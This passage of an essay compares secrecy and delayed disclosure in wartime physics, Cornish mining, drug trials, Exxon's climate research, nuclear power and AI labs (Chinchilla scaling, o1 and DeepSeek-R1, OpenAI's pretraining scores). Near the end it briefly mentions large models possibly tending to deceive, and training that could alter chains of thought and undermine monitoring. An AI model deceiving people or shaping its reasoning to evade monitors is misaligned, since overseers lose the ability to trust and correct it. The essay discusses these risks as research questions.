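An example with invented numbers shows why missing papers can be such strong evidence. Suppose Flerov had thought there was a 10% chance of a secret American project, that such a project would certainly have emptied the journals of nuclear papers, and that there was a 5% chance of finding them empty if there was no project. The missing papers should then have raised his estimate to 69%. The inference works only because physicists had been publishing so much on the subject, since a group that has never published reveals nothing by staying silent.

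The Soviet government recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after its spies had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, so it did not depend on his reasoning. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* describes the many forms of espionage it used to seek technical information. Flerov could infer from the missing articles that a secret existed, but not how to build a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a promising method might alert its rivals in the same way, while leaving researchers who want to understand the method with nothing to study.

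### The dispute over German graphite

One of the results Szilard kept out of print may have affected the German nuclear programme. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, but absorbs hardly any of them. In spring 1940, Herbert Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group also asked him to keep it secret.

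In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement of graphite's diffusion length, which reflects how far neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, gives Bothe's figure as about 35 centimetres, but the correct value was about 50. Other things being equal, absorption varies with the inverse square of this length, so graphite seemed to absorb neutrons about twice as strongly as it does. German scientists gave up on it as a moderator and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of.

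Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi's figure had appeared in print. The figure could also have changed the work of Soviet and British scientists, who paid little attention to carbon at first. Werner Heisenberg, a leading scientist in the German programme, blamed Bothe in a 1967 interview, saying that air between the graphite blocks had absorbed neutrons and spoiled the measurement.

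*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes this story and argues that Bothe was right to consider German graphite impractical. According to a summary of the research by the journal publisher EPJ, American manufacturers could make graphite from petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal and contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. On this view, choosing heavy water was a rational response to a shortage of pure graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had identified the impurities, and army officials took his results into account when they chose heavy water.

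Even if Bothe was right about the graphite he had, Fermi's figure would have shown him that a purer kind could work, which might have given him a reason to look for it. But knowing this would have made little difference if German industry could not have produced enough of it during the war. The recent research makes Weart's scenario less likely, but it cannot show what German scientists would have tried.

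Secrecy let mistakes persist on both sides. EPJ reports that both American and German physicists were using incorrect values for how carbon absorbs and scatters neutrons. In peacetime, Fermi's and Bothe's conflicting results would have appeared in journals within months of each other, and physicists would have tried to find out why they differed.

### How AI companies differ

GCHQ and Breit's committee had nothing to sell. IBM sold equipment, but it withheld its design rules to protect American intelligence rather than its profits. GCHQ overlooked a use that outsiders would pay for, and a company that depends on customers is less likely to make that mistake. But such a company has much less incentive to pursue a discovery that explains a product without improving it.

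AI researchers may rediscover withheld results sooner than cryptographers did, because far more people work on AI than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and several companies are building similar systems. But Diffie and Hellman mainly needed time to think, whereas repeating an experiment on a frontier model can require a training run that few organizations can afford. Outsiders studying a closed AI model also have far less information than those who studied DES, who had every detail except the reasons behind the design and still took until 1990 to find the attack that explained its tables.

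A frontier developer would find it hard to hide its work as completely as GCHQ did, because customers use its models every day and employees who leave for a competitor take some of what they know with them. It also faces no equivalent of the German threat that led rival physicists to stay silent together. The closest parallel is Szilard's failed attempt to arrange such silence in 1939, when the laboratories were competing for credit and money, although Joliot's team had to publish to claim its reward and an AI company does not.

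## Company secrecy in steam engines, medicines, oil and nuclear power

A company often knows more than anyone else about the products it makes or uses, because it runs the tests and sees the failures. In nineteenth-century Cornwall, rival mines shared this knowledge by printing the performance of their steam engines every month. In the twentieth century, drug companies, an oil company and a reactor manufacturer did not pass on information that mattered to other people, though their reasons and the resulting damage differed.

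### Steam engines in Cornwall

Water constantly flooded the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, and mine owners used steam engines to pump it out. They had to ship in coal from Wales, so they cared a great deal about how much an engine burned. They judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning one bushel (84 pounds) of coal. An engine with a duty of 20 million could lift 100,000 pounds of water up a 200-foot shaft on one bushel.

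In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel, so it no longer wasted coal by cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke. The best older engines could raise 7 to 10 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. Watt's early engines reached 18 million and his later ones 26 million. Parliament extended his patent until 1800, and he and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal. They also refused to license the invention to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve it. Some mines installed engines that infringed the patent, but the courts upheld it in 1799. After it expired the next year, Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt.

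Progress did not follow at once. *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that mine owners were content to stop paying Boulton and Watt and neglected the engines at their mines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began a monthly publication, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after Joel Lean, the respected colleague who compiled it. It gave each engine's duty, details of its design and how its operators ran it. The managers hoped to spread the best methods and encourage engineers to outdo one another. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine without patenting it, and other Cornish engineers copied the design.

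William Pole's 1844 treatise *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average duty of about 19.6 million for seventeen of Watt's engines in Cornwall in 1793. Pole reported that since 1821 the average had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. He could not say who deserved the credit, because the improvement had come from so many small changes. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates the rapid growth to roughly 1811–46, after which further gains became harder to find.

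### Why the mines shared

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen introduced the term "collective invention" for the progress rival firms make by sharing the design and performance of their equipment. Each firm uses the information to make its next version a little better. Allen's example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Ironmakers there spent little on research, but when one built a taller furnace that used less fuel, its competitors heard about it and could build theirs taller still. Any firm could use the information, even if it had shared none of its own.

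Nuvolari explains the sharing in Cornwall partly by who owned the mines. Investors usually bought shares in several mines. Someone with money in five mines wanted a coal-saving idea from one to reach the other four, so the rivalry between mines mattered less to the people who paid for the engines. The engineers did compete, but they worked for fees rather than for a single employer, and a high duty in the *Reporter* gave them free advertising.

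Sharing was also an efficient way to improve the engines. An engine's duty depended on its boiler, steam pressure, pump and many other factors, and engineers had no theory to predict which combination would work best. They could only make a small change to an existing design and see what happened. They could learn much more by comparing the results from dozens of engines.

The mines' anger at Boulton and Watt helped keep the arrangement going. Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when its engineers led the world. Arthur Woolf, one of the best of them, had patented an engine in 1804 and tried to charge for it as Boulton and Watt had. Most mines waited until his patent expired in 1818 to install one. He did not patent the improved valve he invented five years later. James Sims patented an engine in 1841 that ranked near the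 top of the *Reporter*'s list, and mine owners avoided that too. The mines managed without the kind of contract Strevens proposed because they disliked buying anything patented.

It is still surprising that sharing did not ruin the mines' profits. *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017) explains this with a model in which an old, expensive technology and a new, cheaper one are both in use. Suppose copper sells for £100 a ton because buyers still need some from mines with costs that high. A mine with a good engine produces it for £70, then finds a way to cut that to £60. It now earns £40 a ton whether or not its neighbour adopts the improvement, provided the neighbour can't expand enough to bring down the price. But if every mine eventually has the good engine and competition has pushed the price down to £70, a mine earns £10 a ton by keeping the improvement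 secret and nothing by sharing it.

Some Cornish mines made huge profits during the years of sharing, and one returned 2,000% to its investors in 1833. Bessen and Nuvolari found a similar pattern in two American industries, where the sharing ended at about the time the model predicts. Mechanics who built power looms freely exchanged designs until the machines had replaced handlooms in the early 1830s, and then took out many more patents. Makers of Bessemer steel, which was then new and cheap, visited one another's mills and exchanged technical staff until 1877, when American steel first made up more than half of the country's rails. The existing mills then closed their patent pool to newcomers. But Bessen and Nuvolari chose cases in which sharing had occurred, so their study cannot show how often firms in the same position keep their secrets.

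On this model, AI companies should lose little by sharing their methods as long as their systems mostly replace more expensive human work and a chip shortage limits how much each can sell. Yet they still withhold those methods. One difference is that customers can switch AI models far more easily than a mine can expand its copper deposit, so AI companies already compete closely. They may also care less about this year's profits than about the chance of dominating the industry later.

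### How much the Reporter achieved

The *Reporter* and Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of each other, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of high-pressure steam. Whether Watt's patent had been holding progress back is also disputed. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, attribute the slow arrival of high-pressure steam to other causes, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous, and suggest that Watt's monopoly may even have hastened it. But even if Trevithick's engine owed nothing to the *Reporter*, the decades of small improvements that followed are what we would expect if engineers were learning from one another's figures.

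Some engineers elsewhere did not believe those figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish claims broke the laws of nature. Another critic called them "gross exaggerations". Most manufacturers in northern England kept Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s, though cheaper coal also gave them less reason to save fuel. Mines varied in how many engines they reported, so the published averages may somewhat overstate Cornish performance. Historians still rely on the reports, and Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, calls them a good source for measuring performance.

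Palmer's theory was wrong. People at the time thought the pressure of the vapour drove the engine, and did not yet see that the engine turned heat into work. The Cornish engineers had shared enough information to double the efficiency of their engines, but they couldn't explain their success either. Still, the published figures contradicted the accepted theory, and anyone trying to improve the theory could see by how much.

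### Antidepressant trials that went unpublished

Drug companies also published a lot of research, but they chose what to publish after they knew the results. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must first submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that fail. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial in advance, so the company cannot later pretend that it was testing something else. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what doctors could read about them in journals.

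| FDA's view of the result | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 that appeared to favour the drug being tested, or 94%. Across all 74 trials, published and unpublished, the figure was 38, or 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set, with the exaggeration ranging from 11 to 69% for individual drugs. They still outperformed dummy pills in the full set.

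The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who worked on this study, had named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes the worst case Rosenthal had in mind. Suppose 100 research teams test a useless drug using the usual standard of proof, which such a drug will pass by chance about 5% of the time. If the five teams with positive results publish and the other 95 put theirs in a drawer, readers will find five successful trials and no failures, and the literature as a whole will be wrong even if every published paper is honest.

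Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and their researchers had not submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The reason makes no difference to a doctor choosing a treatment, but it matters for the remedy, because a law that only banned companies from suppressing papers would not help if editors rejected negative results as dull.

Nobody outside the companies could have deduced the missing results. An independent researcher could have run a new trial, but that takes years and hundreds of patients, and would not have revealed the results of the earlier trials. Turner could make the comparison only because the law had required companies to submit all their results to one place. No similar archive exists for the tests that AI companies run.

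### Compulsory registration

The main remedy is to make researchers announce a trial before it starts. Once a public list shows the trial and the outcome it will measure, outsiders can see when a result is missing, and a company finds it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome. The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered at the start. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. It also required those responsible for many of these trials to post the results on the site within a year of finishing, whether or not a journal published them.

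Registration seems to have changed what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Seventeen of 30 older trials found a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had begun to register the outcome they would measure. Standard treatment was also better by then, which made it harder for a new drug to improve on, so registration may explain only part of the change. In 2022, Turner again examined antidepressant trials, this time of newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported about half of the trials without positive results, compared with roughly one in ten for the older drugs.

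Compliance was poor from the beginning. Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins University, said that most people had no idea how incomplete the register was (Paddock, 2008). The law eventually allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government was slow to use them. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were legally due to report results. Only 41% had met the one-year deadline, and 36% had reported nothing. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ staff to deal with regulators.

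Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine, because an AI company can run a test on its own model hundreds of times in a week before registering it. A drug company cannot secretly try out a trial on a few thousand patients first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point about social media companies, which can experiment privately with different designs and then announce in advance only the one likely to give the answer they want. They note that Facebook employees have published evidence that one of the company's measures against hate speech worked, but say they know of no paper by the company on a measure that failed.

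### Exxon's warming projections

In 2015 journalists discovered memos showing that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause dangerous warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all the available global temperature projections that company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Many of these projections came from the company's own models.

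Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Their projections were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists at the time. They also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age, predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable, and reasonably estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

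The company's public statements were quite different. In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Supran says the company exaggerated the uncertainties, criticized climate models and claimed not to know when warming would be measurable. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told other oil executives that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

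ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a New York court case it won in 2019, though that case concerned whether it had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules. The company has also argued that it can't have hidden its research, because its scientists published papers in journals and took part in international reviews of the evidence. That is a fair answer to the claim that Exxon kept the science to itself, but it doesn't explain why the company's leaders told the public something different.

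Other scientists found out that the planet would warm without seeing Exxon's files. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and government and university researchers went on to publish better models. The public did not know that a company with a strong motive to doubt these results had checked them and privately agreed. An admission by Exxon might have persuaded people who distrusted environmentalists or government scientists, though nobody can say how much sooner governments would have acted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues hold that concealment of this kind led to decades of delay, mainly in acting on the evidence rather than in discovering it.

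Rivalry within the industry did not bring the information out either. Supran and colleagues note that the main American oil and gas trade association had known about the danger since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since the 1960s, and Total, General Motors and Ford since at least the 1970s. Each could have embarrassed a competitor by speaking up, but they all made money from fossil fuels or the machines that burned them. Competing AI companies might similarly not want to expose one another if a finding would make customers or governments distrust all large models.

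### A warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio. The company Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactor, a kind in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the uranium fuel. Water escaped through the open valve, the pressure dropped, and emergency pumps started up to replace the lost water. But steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into a tank connected to the reactor. The operators saw the tank's level rising on a gauge, thought the system was too full, and shut off the pumps. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

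Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw how dangerous the mistake could have been. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly suggested that the company warn the other plants that used its reactors. The following February, Bert Dunn wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same actions could quite possibly, or even probably, have exposed and damaged the fuel. He proposed a rule for when it was safe to turn off the pumps. The staff who dealt with customers worried that his rule might overfill the system, so they asked another department but got no clear answer for months. No warning went out.

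Others had seen parts of the problem. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had investigated the Davis-Besse incident but had not alerted operators elsewhere. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power producer, had worked out on his own that the gauge could mislead in this way. His employer sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978.

On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was running at 97% of full power. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the signal to close it had been sent. When the operators saw the water level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps. Nobody closed the second valve for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

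There is little sign that anyone at Babcock & Wilcox tried to hide the danger, although a company that sells reactors has an obvious reason to say little about their faults. A question got lost between two departments. Union membership or a university degree would not have helped the operators, and neither would their own experience, because their plant had never had this failure. Commercial secrecy would have made it even harder for Dunn's warning to reach the control room, but the warning failed to arrive even without a decision to suppress it.

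### How nuclear companies came to exchange failure reports

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO. Its staff look for problems that could happen again at other plants, as Davis-Besse's did at Three Mile Island, and send every plant an explanation and a list of changes to make. INPO also inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using a team that includes employees of other companies. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money.

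The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, they saw that one bad accident would turn the public against all of them, and they expected tougher regulation if they did not improve. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". A company that admitted to a fault also did not lose customers to a neighbour, because in 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area. AI companies have a similar reason to exchange reports of failures, since one company's accident could harm them all, but they have no such monopolies and could lose customers to a competitor.

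INPO keeps its inspection reports and grades confidential, on the grounds that people will describe their mistakes more honestly if they don't expect them to be made public. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, tried to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public. Plants must also report significant incidents to the NRC, which publishes those reports, but outside researchers can't check INPO's conclusions or see what it chose to leave out.

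American plants became more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also introduced many new rules in those years, and there is no group of similar plants without INPO to compare against.

Private criticism did not always work. INPO had spent years telling the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that it was badly run. The plant stayed open until 1987, when the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut it down. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The industry already knew about this kind of leak, and the plant had access to far more information about other companies' problems than it had in 1977. But its managers had failed to act on signs of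 the leak at their own plant.

### What outsiders could have found for themselves

The cases differ most in whether anyone else could have obtained the missing information:

| Case | What outsiders lacked | Who could discover it independently | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines before 1811 | Comparable figures for many engines | An engineer could test one engine, but hardly dozens | Mine managers chose to publish |
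| Antidepressants | Results of unsuccessful trials | Nobody, short of running new trials | The FDA's files, then registration laws |
| Exxon | The company's private agreement with climate scientists | Other scientists made the same projections, but could not know what Exxon believed | Journalists and researchers who found its records |
| Davis-Besse | How a stuck valve could mislead operators | Michelson largely did | A worse accident and the inquiry that followed |

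Outside researchers may eventually rediscover general laws that AI companies withhold, like the physics in Exxon's files. If a tendency to deceive is common to all large models, for example, a university team may find it in an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can do little to recover the results of a particular test, which are more like those of a drug trial. Only the developer knows how an unreleased model behaved in that test, and even the developer cannot repeat it after deleting that version of the model.

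Independent discovery was also not enough at Three Mile Island. Michelson had understood the danger, but his analysis did not reach the plant's operators. A university researcher who finds a fault in an AI model may have the same difficulty if the company has no duty to reply and other developers do not hear about the fault.

Climate scientists could check the oil companies' claims because they had their own thermometers and satellites. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studying social media and AI to a world in which only oil and gas companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had a convincing legal reason to keep them private. The comparison fits records of how people use AI products, which outsiders can seldom collect, better than it fits the behaviour of released models, which outsiders can test.

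## AI findings that were first withheld and later published

AI developers have withheld some findings that later became public, either because the company decided to disclose them or because a rival published the same thing. Three of these cases concern how large to make a model, how to train it to reason, and whether pretraining still brings gains. The known dates are enough to estimate the disclosure lag in each case, though one case depends on a single source.

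### How to divide a computing budget

A company planning a pretraining run can do only a certain number of calculations, so it has to choose between a larger model and more text. The number of calculations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. With that total fixed, a model with twice as many weights can train on only half as much text.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many fairly small models and found that prediction error fell smoothly as model size, training data or computing power increased. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

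The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, on the same amount of text. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion weights on slightly less.

DeepMind corrected the rule in March 2022. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the size that gave the lowest error for each amount of computing power. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much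 computing power as Gopher's training had needed. Chinchilla correctly answered about 68% of the questions in a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher, and needed far less computing power to run.

Publishing the result let outsiders find mistakes that DeepMind would otherwise have had to find alone. DeepMind had not released the measurements behind one of its three methods, so in 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed them from a graph in the paper. It found that DeepMind had fitted its formula badly, and that a better fit agreed with the other two methods. That same year, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both the 2020 and the 2022 rules and disputed DeepMind's explanation of why they differed.

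At least two companies may have withheld the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders state that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before then. They do not say how they learned this or when the staff worked it out, and no second account seems to confirm it.

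The claim is plausible because Kaplan and several of his co-authors had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, so both companies employed people familiar with the original work. In December 2021 Anthropic described a model with 52 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. That is about eight tokens per weight, far more than GPT-3 had but well short of Chinchilla's 20. But Anthropic may have just wanted a smaller model that was cheaper to use.

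If the OpenAI staff who published the 2020 rule believed it at the time, they or their former colleagues could have known the correction for at most 26 months before DeepMind published it, and perhaps for much less. In the meantime, DeepMind trained a model about four times too large, at great expense. Forecasters who trusted the old rule would also have underestimated what a given budget could achieve and how soon developers would need more text.

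### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. Some employees reportedly thought that a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. Reuters had not seen the letter, and OpenAI did not explain the project.

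Outsiders tried to work out the method behind Q* from its name and from OpenAI's earlier papers. The name suggested a combination of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search procedure. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in May 2023, described training one model to grade each step of another model's solutions to mathematics problems, using 800,000 steps that people had marked. Such a grader could guide a search in which the model writes several possible next steps, keeps the most promising and continues from there. Within days of the first reports about Q*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert proposed that it worked in roughly this way.

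OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that results improved with more training and more computation per answer. But it didn't describe the training problems, the scoring or the algorithm. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

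Many people still thought search was the key. *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, an essay from late 2024, interpreted o1 as a return to the search methods of earlier decades and predicted it would matter far less than people expected.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with performance close to o1's, along with a paper on how the company had made it. In the central experiment, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and a program scored them mainly on whether the final answer was right. The training algorithm then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. For example, if one solution in four was correct, the average score would be 0.25, so the algorithm would make the correct solution, with a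 score of 1, more likely and the other three less likely.

Although nobody graded the individual steps, the model learned to write longer chains of thought and to go back and check its work. Its success rate on the same mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek started the training of the finished model, R1, with some worked examples and added further rounds of training.

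The paper also described two failed approaches, the same two that outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using. DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether it was right, and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. It had also tried search, but a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to judge half-finished solutions well enough. The researchers warned that their failure did not prove the methods could never work, but it gave laboratories considering either one a reason to try something else first.

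Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, responded that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similarly simple method the same month. But both companies already knew from o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, which removed much of the risk of trying it.

Counting from the Q* reports, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and a detailed recipe took 14 months to become public. Both figures are minimums, since the work must have begun before Reuters heard about it. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method, which would mean OpenAI did not know how far ahead it was.

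DeepSeek's R1 paper showed one way to train a reasoning model, but OpenAI never published its own method. Buck and Anders would still like to know how companies train their best reasoning models, because training that rewards a pleasing answer may also change the chain of thought before it. Korbak and colleagues raised this as a risk to monitoring, and DeepSeek's paper cannot show whether it is happening at another company.

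### Whether pretraining had stalled

While outsiders guessed about o1, they also argued over whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. Employees who had tested OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, reportedly found that it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The essay that dismissed o1 collected these reports and concluded that AI was levelling off below the ability of human experts.

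Altman insisted publicly that there was no wall. Willison (2024) pointed out a reason for outsiders to doubt him in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, where he recommended an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. The three researchers advised readers to give less weight to industry insiders' views, because insiders gain commercially if people believe that progress will continue. Yet much of the evidence for a plateau also came from insiders, through leaks and interviews, and nobody outside the companies had the measurements to check either claim.

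OpenAI released some of those measurements on November 22, 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is a model's average error when predicting the next token of text it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and averages the results. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity would be 1.04.

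The published scores can be converted back into a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

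These small differences compound over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a correct 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than a model that scores 0.91 does.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell sharply during 2026. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, took the figures as support.

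The people who saw a plateau in 2024 were largely right about the models OpenAI was selling, but wrong to treat the plateau as a limit on further progress. They could have had some warning, because Orion, the model that had disappointed its testers, became GPT-4.5 and improved on GPT-4's score. The essay was also wrong about reasoning models, which drove much of the progress that was supposedly ending.

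If OpenAI had published its scores in December 2024, the mistaken forecast might have seemed more convincing, because most of the scores were flat. The later gains came largely from research and investments that had not yet produced results. Insiders knew the scores and the research plans, but could not have known the plans would succeed.

### Doubts about the scores

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Zvi reports a concern that the graph does not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's errors on a piece of code add up to 200. If the tokenizer cuts the code into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 240 longer tokens, the same total error gives 0.83, and the model looks worse although it predicts the code just as well. GPT-4o's tokenizer has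 a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so the change could have hidden some progress. It could not explain the improvement in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. Zvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. The test data are a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Using the same snapshot for every model makes the comparison fairer. But adding more code to a model's training data would improve its score on this test without necessarily making it better at predicting ordinary English.

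Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because the companies use different tokenizers and test data. OpenAI let Microsoft run the same test on Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which has the same tokenizer. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case and suggested that companies might need to measure error per byte of text instead, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

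The figures also don't show how much computing power went into each model. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against it. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Yet the 2024 argument over whether scaling had stalled was about how much extra computing power improves models.

Pachocki argues that lower log-perplexity leads to new abilities, but he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Zvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at a score of around 0.76, but he questions whether the score was the cause, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its score. PYMNTS reports a further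 objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can get a low score by predicting a common mistake if the test text contains it.

### Why OpenAI published the figures

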